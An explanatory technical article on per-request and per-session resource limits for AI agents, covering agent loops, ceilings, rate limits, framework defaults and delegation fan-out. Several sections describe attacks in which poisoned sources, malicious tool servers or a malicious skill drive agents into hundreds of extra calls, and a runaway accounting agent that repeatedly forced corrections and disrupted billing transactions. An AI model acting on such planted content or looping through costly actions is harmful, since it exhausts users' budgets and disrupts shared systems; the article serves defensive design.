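# Per-request and per-session resource limits for AI agents

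## Requests, sessions and the limits placed on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or paying for an order, and other software carries them out. Each action can lead to another, so one instruction from a user can set off a few operations or several hundred. A resource limit caps the operations, time or money an agent can use, either on a single instruction or over a whole conversation. Operators set these limits to stop a faulty or hijacked agent from running up a large bill, tying up shared systems or spending its owner's funds.

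### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The loop starts with a model call, in which the surrounding software sends the model the instruction and descriptions of the available tools. If the reply names a tool, the software runs it (a tool call), adds the result to the context (the text the model receives), and makes another model call with the longer context. The loop ends when a reply names no tool, or when something outside the model stops it.

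Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of an agent fixing a bug in login code in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a library for building agents. In its first reply, the model asks to run the test suite, and three tests fail. In its second, it asks to read the source file and the test file. In its third, it asks to edit the source and run the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth reply contains only text reporting the fix, so the loop stops. The instruction led to four model calls and five tool calls, which is about as short as a coding job gets. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

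Later calls also tend to be larger than earlier ones, because the software sends the accumulated context again each time. Vendors bill by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. inerciatech's *Bounding your agent*, a post on a small engineering blog, describes a ten-step agent that adds 500 tokens to its context at every step. The first step uses 1,000 input tokens and the tenth uses 5,500. The whole run uses 32,500, compared with 10,000 if the context had stayed at its original size. Vendors discount text that they have processed recently (Anthropic charges around a tenth of the normal input price, by inerciatech's figures), so the bill still grows but can grow more slowly than the token count.

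### Four scopes and their competing names

Every limit needs a scope, meaning the stretch of activity over which a count accumulates before it starts again from zero. Four scopes nest inside one another:

- A call is one invocation of a model or of a tool.
- A request is all the work an agent does in answer to one instruction, including the work of any sub-agents (further agents that it starts to handle part of the job).
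- A session is a series of requests that share a conversation or a login.
- An account takes in every session that one customer, team or access key pays for.

Products use these words differently, which changes what a setting does. "Request" causes the most confusion. Many operators route their traffic through a gateway, a service that model or tool calls pass through and that can count or refuse them. A gateway receives one web request per model call, so gateway vendors tend to use "request" for a single call. In a post about TokenOps, its own system for controlling agents' costs, Microsoft treats this as the basic weakness of gateways: separate calls arrive under an access key, with nothing to show which of them belong to the same piece of work. A "per-request" token limit on such a gateway caps the size of each call, so an agent that makes 300 small calls will never reach it.

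"Turn" is nearly as ambiguous. In Anthropic's SDK a turn is one pass through the loop, while in OpenAI's Codex it is everything between the user's message and the final answer. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (Vaughan, 2026) describes turns as part of threads, which are saved conversations that a user can resume or fork. "20 turns" could therefore mean about twenty model calls or twenty instructions. Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about its own setting. According to the platform documentation, the cap counts only turns that use tools, but according to the Claude Code documentation, the closing text reply needs its own turn, and if none is left the run ends in an error with no final answer.

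The word "session" can mislead in the other direction. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway, and LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on model calls and on dollars "per session". Here a session is whatever set of calls carries the same trace identifier, a label that the calling software attaches. A developer who generates a fresh label for each instruction gets a per-request ceiling; one who reuses the label throughout a conversation gets a per-session ceiling, from the same setting. The counters also expire after an hour by default, so a long job may receive a fresh allowance partway through. (Microsoft's comparison of budget tools leaves out these session caps and lists LiteLLM's budgets as covering only projects and users. Microsoft was comparing other products with its own.)

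Two protocols that agents use to call one another, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), have identifiers for both middle scopes. As inerciatech explains, ACP attaches a run identifier and a session identifier to each run, and A2A gives each task an identifier and groups related tasks under a context. Neither protocol has a standard field for a budget.

| Product or protocol | Its word | What the word covers |
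|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | turn | one pass of the loop: a model call and the tool calls it leads to |
| OpenAI's Codex | turn | a request |
| OpenAI's Codex, in Vaughan's account | thread | a session |
| Most gateways, according to Microsoft | request | one model call |
| LiteLLM's agent budgets | session | a request or a session, depending on how the caller labels its calls |
| Microsoft's TokenOps | run | a request |
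| ACP, according to inerciatech | run, session | a request, a session |
| A2A, according to inerciatech | task, context | roughly a request, a group of related requests |

### Ceilings, rate limits and alerts

Vendors also use "limit" for three mechanisms that behave quite differently once an agent starts to misbehave.

A ceiling is a limit on total consumption. The gateway or agent software keeps a running total, checks it before each new call, and refuses the call if the total has reached the ceiling. LiteLLM's example configuration sets ceilings of 25 model calls and $5 per session. The sample error message shows spending of $5.0032, slightly over the ceiling, because the gateway adds the cost of a call only after the call has succeeded.

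A rate limit restricts how many events may start in a period of time, whatever each of them consumes. The usual way to build one is the token bucket (these tokens are permits, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that models process). The bucket holds at most *B* permits and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits per second until it is full. Each event takes one permit. When the bucket is empty, new events wait or fail. Starting from a full bucket, the number of events that can begin in *t* seconds is therefore at most

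*N*(*t*) = *B* + *rt*

If a bucket holds ten permits and gains one every six seconds, a user can send ten instructions at once and then ten a minute, or 610 in the first hour. This bounds consumption reasonably well for a chat service that answers each instruction with one model call, but not for an agent, because a permit admits an instruction however much work follows. If each instruction leads to 300 calls, the initial burst alone leads to 3,000 calls.

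The operator could instead put the bucket in front of the model calls. This slows a looping agent and protects the service from overload, but the bucket keeps refilling, so an agent limited to ten calls a minute can still make 14,400 calls a day until someone notices. Requiring more permits for larger calls leaves the same problem, because a rate limit only controls how fast the agent spends. The operator needs a ceiling to limit the total.

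An alert is weaker still, because it messages someone when a total crosses a threshold but doesn't stop the agent from consuming more. How much more the agent spends depends on how quickly a person reacts. If an agent spends 50 cents a minute and the alert arrives at midnight, it will spend another $240 before the recipient reads the message at 8 a.m.

A monthly spending cap can stop an agent mid-run only if it tracks spending as calls are made. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on a key or team cannot stop a runaway agent, because the total isn't known until after the overspending run has finished. This is true of caps that rely on delayed billing data, but not of all caps. In its own comparison, Microsoft says that LiteLLM and two other gateways, Portkey and Cloudflare's, enforce budgets in the path of each call, which allows them to cut off an agent while it is working. However, if one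 request uses up a team's monthly budget, the rest of the team has nothing left to spend. A session ceiling has the same problem on a smaller scale, since one request can use up the budget for the whole session.

### Denial of wallet and OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

Security researchers worried about runaway bills before agents were common. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) described an attack on serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which the provider runs a customer's functions on demand, adds capacity automatically and charges for use. They defined denial of wallet as "forced financial exhaustion". A classic denial-of-service attack floods a system until it stops responding. On serverless hosting, the flood may never cause an outage, because the provider keeps adding capacity and the victim keeps paying for it. *Detection of Compromised Functions in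 a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) identifies the budget as the resource that a denial-of-wallet attack exhausts. Kelly and colleagues also warned that such attacks could get past defences designed for denial of service.

The term has since been applied to language models, largely through OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users make excessive, uncontrolled use of a model. Of its seven example vulnerabilities, one is denial of wallet and three concern oversized, endless or unusually demanding inputs. The other three are ways of copying or stealing a model, which take many queries but do harm even if the victim can easily afford the bill. Of the countermeasures aimed at consumption, the most specific is a rate limit, which restricts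 how many requests one source can make in a given period. OWASP also recommends timeouts, a limit on total actions, and preventing any single user or request from consuming too much, but it does not explain how to build any of these for an agent.

OWASP (2026) replaced that text on 3 August, when it published its 2026 list and moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. The entry is now labelled LLM06:2026, although Microsoft's post and plenty of other material still cite LLM10. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the new entry centres on cost asymmetry, because an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, and reasoning models and chains of connected tools multiply the effect. Invicti reports that the entry no longer treats limits on the number of requests as sufficient by themselves and recommends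 token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still lists request quotas among the recommendations for 2026.

The higher ranking deserves some caution because OWASP based three-quarters of the weight on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on a set of 6,639 classified incidents. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the people who secure these systems take the problem more seriously than they used to, but it doesn't show how often agents overspend or by how much.

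An agent can also use up a budget with no attacker involved. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, quotes Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, as saying that one user request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". He says the result is much the same whether an attacker caused it or the agent got caught in a loop. Strictly, only the attack is denial of wallet. A ceiling works the same way in both cases, which helps because the two can be hard to tell apart while they are happening.

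### What a ceiling can count

Cohen's list of remedies includes budgets per user and per session, limits on agent steps and tool calls, timeouts, and controls on how many operations run at once. It has no limit on how far agents may delegate to other agents, and none on the money an agent pays to outsiders. With those two added, there are five quantities worth a ceiling, and each of them misses something:

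- The number of calls is the easiest to count. It misses their size: one call with a long context and a lot of reasoning can cost more than dozens of small ones.
- Delegation depth is the number of levels of sub-agents between the agent that received the instruction and the one now acting. It misses fan-out, the number of sub-agents or calls that one agent starts, so fifty sub-agents side by side are no deeper than one. (Microsoft uses "depth" for the number of steps taken in sequence, which is a different thing.)
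- Duration catches a tool that has stalled while costing almost nothing. It misses work done in parallel, where twenty sub-agents can spend twenty times as much in the same minute.
- Running cost, the price of the agent's own model and tool calls, is closest to what a denial-of-wallet attack goes after. It misses stalls, and it misses purchases. An agent can order a $2,000 laptop with a few cents' worth of computation.
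- Cumulative transaction value is the total an agent has paid or committed to third parties within a stated scope. It misses the computation that led up to each payment, and any damage that has no price on it, such as a deleted file.

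## How one request can exhaust a session's budget

A rate limit on incoming requests counts each request once, no matter how many tool calls it leads to, and that number varies widely. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. The median request led to two tool calls and the average was 10.8, but one request in a hundred led to 113 or more. At list prices, the median request cost $0.33 and the average was $1.01, so a minority of expensive requests accounted for much of the spending.

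Operators can't reliably pick out expensive requests by reading the instructions. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. With the same task, model and surrounding software, the most expensive of the four runs used on average about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest gap was thirtyfold. The repair tasks also used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, so a limit designed for chat can be far too low for an agent.

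An attacker can deliberately increase how much a single request consumes. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics to look up. The agent made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off in place, it made one call, at a simulated cost of two cents. Forcepoint chose the price per call and when the first run stopped, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. The company told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack in the wild.

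### The accounting agent

A faulty loop can do more damage than Forcepoint's simulated attack. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) relays a case study from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security-consulting business. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (calls to other software services) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

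Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more background, which he attributes to the same report. The agent was reconciling anomalies in the ledger of a global financial-services company when it came across a corrupted null value (a null normally marks an empty field). It called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. Churchill adds that the agent could write directly to internal billing databases, which would explain how the loop interfered with transactions.

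These figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. Zhu and colleagues put the average cost of one pass of the loop in coding work at 11 cents, so these calls cost around thirty times as much. Help Net Security doesn't explain the difference. If one instruction or scheduled trigger started the reconciliation, a rate limit on incoming requests would have counted only one request in that hour.

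Churchill recommends that the software check a cumulative budget and a cap on the rate of calls before each billable action. The budget matters more. In his hypothetical example, the rate cap halts the agent at its 200th call, after it would have spent about $670 at the average price. A $20 budget would have stopped it at about the sixth call.

Agents show a milder form of the same persistence in ordinary work. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that every model failed, and found that the models generally used more tokens on the failures. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading. These extra steps are also the most expensive part of the request.

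### Why later steps cost more

The software resends the accumulated context at every step, so the cost of a request grows faster than its number of steps. Suppose that the first step reads *b* tokens and that each step adds *d* tokens for the next one to read. Step *k* then reads *b* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens. Adding up steps 1 to *n* gives the total input:

*T*(*n*) = *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second roughly with its square. For inerciatech's ten-step agent, with *b* = 1,000 and *d* = 500, the formula gives the same total of 32,500.

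For coding agents, 2,000 is a reasonable round figure for *d*. Zhu and colleagues found that on steps where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex. The table below gives the totals for *b* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000. The last column converts each total into full-price tokens, assuming the vendor charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed.

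| Steps | Tokens read on the last step | Total tokens read | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 25 | 53,000 | 725,000 | 120,200 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | 362,700 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | 1,222,700 |

Going from 25 steps to 100 multiplies the steps by four and the tokens by about 14. (Bai and colleagues call the growth in input exponential. If each step adds a similar amount it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

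Caching makes long requests much cheaper, but they still cost disproportionately more than short ones. Zhu and colleagues and *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten agents' contexts, price recently processed text at about one-tenth of the full rate. A token then costs the full price on the step where it first appears and a tenth of that on every later step. Over 100 steps, this cuts the input bill by a factor of 8.5, but the 100-step request still costs about ten times as much as the 25-step one.

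In the coding logs, discounted rereading was the largest expense, at 59.5% of the total, followed by new input at 29.2% and output at 11.2%. Vendors keep processed text for a limited time, so the discount lapses if the next call comes too late. Most of the cache misses that Zhu and colleagues recorded came between requests, while the user was reading or typing.

Every model has a maximum context length. When the context nears that limit, agent software usually replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Just under a tenth of the sessions in the logs included at least one compaction. Suppose that the agent in the table compacts after every 100 steps and returns to 5,000 tokens each time. Over a thousand steps, it reads 104 million tokens, compared with about a billion if the context had kept growing. Each further 100 steps still adds 10.4 million. *Beyond Token Savings*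 points out that a threshold on the size of one prompt doesn't limit the total over a run.

Trimming the context can increase costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

### Why a cap on each reply does not cap the request

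Developers can set a maximum length for each model reply, but this doesn't limit a request's total output because it doesn't limit the number of model calls. If the maximum is *M* tokens and a request makes *n* calls, the request can produce up to *nM* tokens of output. With *M* = 16,384, a request that makes 300 calls could generate 4.9 million tokens without any reply exceeding the maximum. The setting is easy to mistake for a spending limit, and shared names add to the confusion. According to Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, "max_tokens" caps a single response when set on a model, but counts all input and output when set on a budget.

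Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured how far an attacker could exploit the difference between *M* and *nM*. They ran 464 queries that each needed only one tool, first with harmless tool servers and then with malicious ones. They tested six models in a simulator, with *M* set at 16,384 tokens. Under attack, the average output per query ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, depending on the model and the set of queries, so every average was more than three times the limit for one reply.

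Token use under attack was 65 to 658 times normal. Mistral Large had the highest multiple, partly because it had used only 87 tokens per query before the attack. The totals under attack differ far less between models than the multiples do, and they are more useful for setting a budget.

Most of the answers were still correct. Depending on the model and the queries, between 76% and 96% of the attacked queries both ran long and achieved the user's goal. With harmless servers, the success rate was between 84% and 100%. An operator who checked only the final answers would have missed most of the attacks. The attacks also slowed a harmless task on the same hardware to about half its normal speed, so they could also slow down users who weren't paying the bill. Caps on the session's tokens or tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use up the full allowance.

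The simulator returned prepared tool results and left out much of what a working agent has in its context. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with three commercially available models. The malicious component was a skill, an add-on that gives the agent instructions and code for a particular job. It increased input tokens by 2.74 to 16.40 times compared with an ordinary request.

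| Model | Ordinary request | Strongest attack setting | Expected result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 input tokens, $0.02 | 218,697 input tokens, $0.29 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 input tokens, $0.01 | 154,844 input tokens, $0.02 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 input tokens, $0.19 | 310,394 input tokens, $1.01 | no |

In the last row, the user would have paid about five times the usual price and received no usable answer. Dong and colleagues calculated these costs from list prices and describe them as upper bounds. About 95% of Claude's input in that row came from the cache, so if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input cost would have risen about threefold instead of fivefold.

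These multiples are far smaller than those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, largely because the two papers measured different things. *Beyond Max Tokens* counted output tokens, starting from queries that needed very few. *Clawdrain*'s headline figure is for input tokens, on an installation where even an ordinary request read at least 13,000. The *Clawdrain* results are the better guide to what an attack might add to a bill today, although three models on one agent are a small sample. They also show a limitation of the *nM* bound, which covers only output. No model in *Clawdrain*'s main comparison produced more than 5,333 output tokens over a whole request, so the cap of 16,384 per reply in *Beyond Max Tokens* would never have taken effect. Nearly all the extra tokens were context that the model read again.

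### Why a ceiling on each request is not enough

A ceiling on the whole request deals with long chains of calls, but it starts again from zero with the next instruction. Docker objects to this arrangement. If a user could spend a 50-cent budget again with every message, its documentation argues, the budget "would not be a ceiling at all". Docker's own budgets last for a session, so spending accumulates from one message to the next and returns to zero only when a new session starts. (The same page introduces the budget as a cap on "a single run", which is easy to read as a single request.)

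Docker overstates its case slightly, since a renewed budget does limit the damage that any one request can do. It just doesn't limit how many requests there are. Let *R* be the ceiling on a request, *S* the ceiling on a session and *m* the number of requests in the session. The most that the session can cost is then

*E* = min(*S*, *mR*)

With *R* = $2 and *S* = $20, the maximum exposure is:

| Requests in the session | Request ceiling only | Session ceiling only | Both |
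|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $20 | $2 |
| 5 | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| 10 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 50 | $100 | $20 | $20 |

If only the session has a ceiling, a faulty first request can spend all $20 and leave nothing for the user's next instruction. If each request also has a $2 ceiling, at least $18 remains after the first request. Using up the session's budget then takes at least *S*/*R* requests, which is ten in this example.

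The median session in Zhu and colleagues' logs contained one request, and only the request ceiling matters in a session that short. One session in a hundred contained at least 137 requests. With a $2 request ceiling and no session ceiling, a 137-request session could cost $274.

The bound holds exactly only if the software blocks a call before it exceeds a ceiling. Docker checks its budgets between turns, so a session can exceed its ceiling by as much as the turn in progress uses.

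Later requests also tend to cost more than earlier ones, because they start with the context already accumulated. The agent in the earlier table reads 725,000 tokens in its first 25-step request. Its next request starts with 55,000 tokens of context instead of 5,000, so another 25 steps of the same kind will read 1,975,000 tokens, 2.7 times as many. If the user has paused long enough for the cache to expire, the provider also charges full price for the whole history on the first of those steps.

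In an example from OWASP's 2026 list, quoted by SC Media, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, and no single request triggers a rate limit. If the cost rises steadily, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. Each turn stays well below a $2 request ceiling, but a $20 session ceiling would stop the agent before the hundredth turn.

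### Nested limits

Session ceilings have the same weakness one level up, because each new session brings a new budget. Thirty sessions at $20 each come to $600. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, addresses this by recommending nested limits per cycle, per task and per day, which software checks before each call. It also recommends automatic cut-offs based on each session's iteration count and running cost, which adds a fourth level.

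AWS's three main limits are a per-cycle limit for individual runaway loops, a per-task limit for the combined work inside one user request, and a per-day limit for sustained high usage. The per-cycle limit is doubtful protection against runaway loops. AWS appears to use "cycle" to mean a single pass of the loop, so the limit can stop only a pass that is itself too expensive. A loop of moderately priced passes will get through, just as *n* replies of permitted length can add up to *nM* tokens. For example, a per-cycle limit of $5 would have allowed the accounting agent's average call every time.

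A per-task limit would have stopped the faulty request within a few calls. A per-day limit of $1,000 would also have stopped it, but only after about 300 calls and a little over a minute at the agent's average price and speed. Every other agent drawing on the same allowance would then have had to stop until the next day. Narrower limits stop a faulty request before it uses much of the shared allowance.

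If *D* is the ceiling for a day, then *k* sessions of *m* requests each can cost at most

min(*D*, *k* × min(*S*, *mR*))

With a daily ceiling of *D* = $100, the thirty sessions can spend a total of $100 instead of $600. A ceiling only has an effect if it is lower than the one outside it. A $20 limit on each request adds nothing in a session limited to $20, because the session runs out at the same moment. The daily ceiling also renews, so $100 a day still permits $3,000 over a 30-day month.

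## Limits on call counts and delegation depth

The simplest limits count events, so the software doesn't have to calculate costs. How much they protect depends on which event they count. Frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, count different events under similar names, and a single event can involve a lot of work.

### What the counters count

Limits usually count model turns, where a turn is one model call plus any tool calls in the reply. A turn limit bounds the model calls but not the tool calls, because one reply can contain many tool calls. The reference page for TanStack's *maxIterations*, a setting in a JavaScript library, recommends a separate check for anyone who needs a tool-call budget.

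The number of tool calls a limit allows also depends on when the software checks it. According to Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, the library checks its limits only at the start of each pass through the loop, so any tools the model has already requested still run. An agent limited to one turn could make fifty searches if the model requested all fifty in its first reply.

A limit on tool calls covers that case, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model. LangChain, a company that makes several widely used agent libraries, offers a tool-call limit that by default blocks the excess calls and lets the model continue until it ends the run itself. The model can keep attempting blocked calls, and each attempt requires another paid model call. A companion component, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, limits the model calls themselves.

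Developers can also cap the tool calls within one turn. An example in PraisonAI's *Execution Config* allows 20 iterations, with up to five tool calls per turn. If each iteration is one turn, the agent can make at most 100 tool calls.

LangChain's tool-call limit can apply to all tools together or to one named tool. A per-tool limit suits agents whose tools differ in price or risk. A developer might allow a hundred file reads but only five paid searches, whereas an overall limit of 105 calls would let the agent use all of them for searches.

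These counters don't measure the size of a call, so they miss an older kind of attack. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier denial-of-service attacks on language models mostly tried to provoke one excessively long output in a single interaction, which a call counter would record as one call. Limiting the length of each reply is the right defence against these attacks.

### Defaults in four frameworks

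OpenAI's Agents SDK counts model turns and raises an error if a run exceeds the `max_turns` setting, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Tessl's *Core Agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives the default as 10. That is low for coding work. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, one request in a hundred led to at least 113 tool calls.

An agent in this SDK can pass the conversation to another agent, a step that OpenAI calls a handoff. The second agent continues in the same run and uses up the same allowance of turns. If a tool starts a new run, however, that run has its own `max_turns` and its own count. (Another OpenAI page, also titled *Running agents*, calls the whole run one "application-level turn".)

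In LangGraph, the LangChain library for agents with a more elaborate structure, a developer describes the agent as a graph. Nodes are functions that do the work, and edges determine which node runs next. LangChain's *Graph API* explains that execution advances in super-steps. Nodes that run one after another take a super-step each, while nodes that run in parallel share one. LangGraph's "recursion limit" is the maximum number of super-steps in a run and is unrelated to how deeply agents are nested.

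A LangGraph node can also start a parallel worker for each item in a list whose length is known only at run time. If it starts 500 workers and each makes one model call, the run makes 500 model calls in one super-step.

The default recursion limit depends on the programming language. In Python it is 10,007 super-steps from version 1.1.4 onwards, and it was 10,000 in the versions just before. In JavaScript it is 25, according to LangChain's *Graph API overview*. The *recursion_limit* entry in the Python reference for LangChain's core library also still gives 25, and defines the setting as the number of times a call can recurse, which helps explain the confusion about the default.

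With the lower default of 25 super-steps, a simple agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node can make 13 model calls. With the Python default of 10,007, it can make 5,004, which would cost about $550 at the average of 11 cents per pass that Zhu and colleagues found in coding work. The Python default will eventually end an infinite loop, but it is far too high to serve as a budget.

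LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows the typical cause of hitting the limit, an endless loop in which two nodes lead to each other with no exit. Complex graphs can also reach the default limit without any fault, and for these the page suggests setting a higher value, such as 1,000. Developers should rule out an endless loop before raising the limit, since a higher limit only makes a faulty loop more expensive.

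CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, limits how many iterations an agent can use on each task. A job can contain several tasks, so one with six tasks and a limit of 20 could use 120 iterations. Sources disagree on the default limit. *Customizing Agents*, from an older copy of CrewAI's documentation, gives 25, while a reply in the CrewAI forum thread *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end* gives 20. Developers who depend on this limit are safer setting it themselves.

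| Framework and setting | What it counts | Scope | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | model turns | one run | 10 (version 0.6.0) |
| LangGraph for Python, `recursion_limit` | super-steps | one run | 10,007 |
| LangGraph for JavaScript, `recursionLimit` | super-steps | one run | 25 |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | calls to all tools or to one named tool | one run, one thread or both | no limit |
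| CrewAI, `max_iter` | one agent's iterations | one task | 20 or 25, depending on the source |

Of these, only LangChain's call limits can cap both a request, which LangChain calls a run, and a session, which it calls a thread. The other limits reset with each run or task.

### Delegation depth and fan-out

Limits on each agent become much weaker once agents can start other agents. Take the agent that received the instruction as depth 0, and suppose that every agent above the maximum depth *d* starts *b* sub-agents. There is one agent at depth 0, *b* at depth 1, *b*² at depth 2 and so on. The total is

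*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

Multiplying both sides by *b* and subtracting the original equation cancels all but two of the terms, which leaves *bN* − *N* = *b*^(*d*+1) − 1. For *b* greater than 1, this gives

*N* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1)

If each of the *N* agents may make *c* calls, the whole request can make up to *cN* calls. The last column of this table assumes a limit of 25 calls per agent.

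| Sub-agents per agent (*b*) | Maximum depth (*d*) | Agents (*N*) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | 775 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 4 | 781 | 19,525 |
| 25 | 2 | 651 | 16,275 |

If each agent can make up to 25 calls and start five sub-agents, and delegation can go four levels below the first agent, a single request can create 781 agents and make 19,525 calls, even though each setting looks modest when a developer configures a single agent. About four-fifths of those agents are at the deepest level.

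The last row shows the case where the operator doesn't limit fan-out. If starting a sub-agent takes one tool call, an agent with 25 tool calls can start up to 25 sub-agents, and two levels of delegation can produce up to 651 agents in total. If the operator limits model turns instead of tool calls, the number of sub-agents is unbounded, because the model can request any number of them in one reply.

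Combining limits on calls per agent, sub-agents per agent and delegation depth is a poor way to cap a request's total calls. Suppose an operator wants no request to exceed 200 calls, but allows three sub-agents per agent and a depth of three. A request could then start up to 40 agents, so each can have only five calls, which is too few for much useful work. Most requests will never start 40 agents, but the operator has to set the per-agent limit as if they might. A single counter shared by all the agents avoids this problem, because a request with two agents can use the same 200 calls as a request with 40.

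A depth limit is still useful because it stops chains of delegation that per-agent limits miss. If one agent delegates a job to a second, which delegates it to a copy of the first, and so on, each agent may make only one or two calls, too few to reach its own limit. OpenAI's SDK also allows two agents to hand a conversation back and forth within the same run. Each agent replaces the other, so the depth never changes, and the turn limit stops the loop instead.

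### Whether the limit itself is allowed

A limit of 25 may allow 24, 25 or 26 calls, depending on whether the software adds to the counter before or after the call, and whether it blocks when the counter reaches the limit or only when the counter exceeds the limit. LiteLLM adds one for each model call and refuses the call if the counter then exceeds the limit, so a setting of 25 allows 25 calls.

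Waxell's *Recursion Bound Policy*, documentation from a company that sells controls for agents, describes a different rule, which blocks the agent as soon as a counter equals its limit. A tool-call limit of 25 therefore allows 24 calls, and a depth limit of 2 allows one level of delegation. The default limits are 8 reasoning steps, 25 tool calls, a delegation depth of 3 and 50 user turns.

A difference of one level of delegation can matter, although a difference of one call rarely does. Under Waxell's rule, the default depth of 3 allows two levels of sub-agents. If every agent starts five sub-agents, that makes 31 agents, including the first. An operator who copies the same number into software that blocks only above the limit gets three levels and up to 156 agents.

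The documentation says that a limit of 0 means no delegation, but the published rule would block every agent at the start, including those that never delegate, because the policy treats a missing counter as zero, which already reaches the limit. A limit of 1 is enough to catch any delegation. Waxell's sample policy for a research agent uses that value, but it only issues a warning when the agent reaches the limit, so the agent can still delegate.

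The same documentation mentions a more serious problem, which is that the policy reads its counters from the agent software and does not maintain them. If the software never increases the tool-call counter, the policy always reads zero and never blocks anything. Developers can find this kind of fault, and confirm exactly how many calls a limit allows, by setting a limit of two or three in a test and counting the calls that get through.

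### Retries that multiply

Agent software usually repeats a failed operation in case the failure was temporary. This is sensible in one place and expensive in several. Suppose that an agent needs data from a web service that has gone down:

1. The model asks for the tool, sees an error and asks again, up to three times in all.
2. The tool's own code makes three attempts each time the model asks.
3. The networking library underneath makes three attempts for each of those.

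The service receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, while a counter of the model's tool calls records three. If the service charges for failed calls, the operator pays for 27. A fourth layer would raise the total to 81.

A limit on retries allows one more attempt than the same limit on attempts, because the first attempt doesn't count as a retry. CrewAI's older documentation gives a default of two retries when a task fails, which allows three attempts. With *r* retries at each of *L* layers, the number of attempts can reach (1 + *r*)^*L*. Three layers that each allow three retries can therefore make 64 calls, compared with 27 if each layer allows three attempts.

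Developers may not know about every layer that retries. OpenAI's SDK, for example, automatically retries when another operation has locked the conversation. It is safest to enable retries in only one layer. Where that isn't possible, a counter beneath all the layers will at least record the calls that leave the system.

### Detecting repeated calls

An agent that repeats a call and gets the same error is probably stuck, and a check for repetition can stop it long before it reaches a general limit. *Max Iterations*, from LangChain's early documentation, demonstrates this behaviour with a deliberately misleading prompt. The prompt tells the agent that a tool called Jester works only on the third call and that anyone who says the tool is invalid is lying. The agent calls Jester with the input "foo", gets an error because no such tool exists, and repeats the call exactly. A limit of two iterations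 then ends the run.

The general ceiling in that example happened to be low enough, but a repetition check would work the same way with a ceiling of 500. The software combines the tool's name and arguments into a fingerprint, counts how often each fingerprint occurs during the request, and blocks the call after, say, the third occurrence. It should first put the arguments in a fixed order and leave out values that change every time, such as timestamps. Counting over the whole request is better than comparing each call with the previous one, which would miss an agent that alternates between two failing calls.

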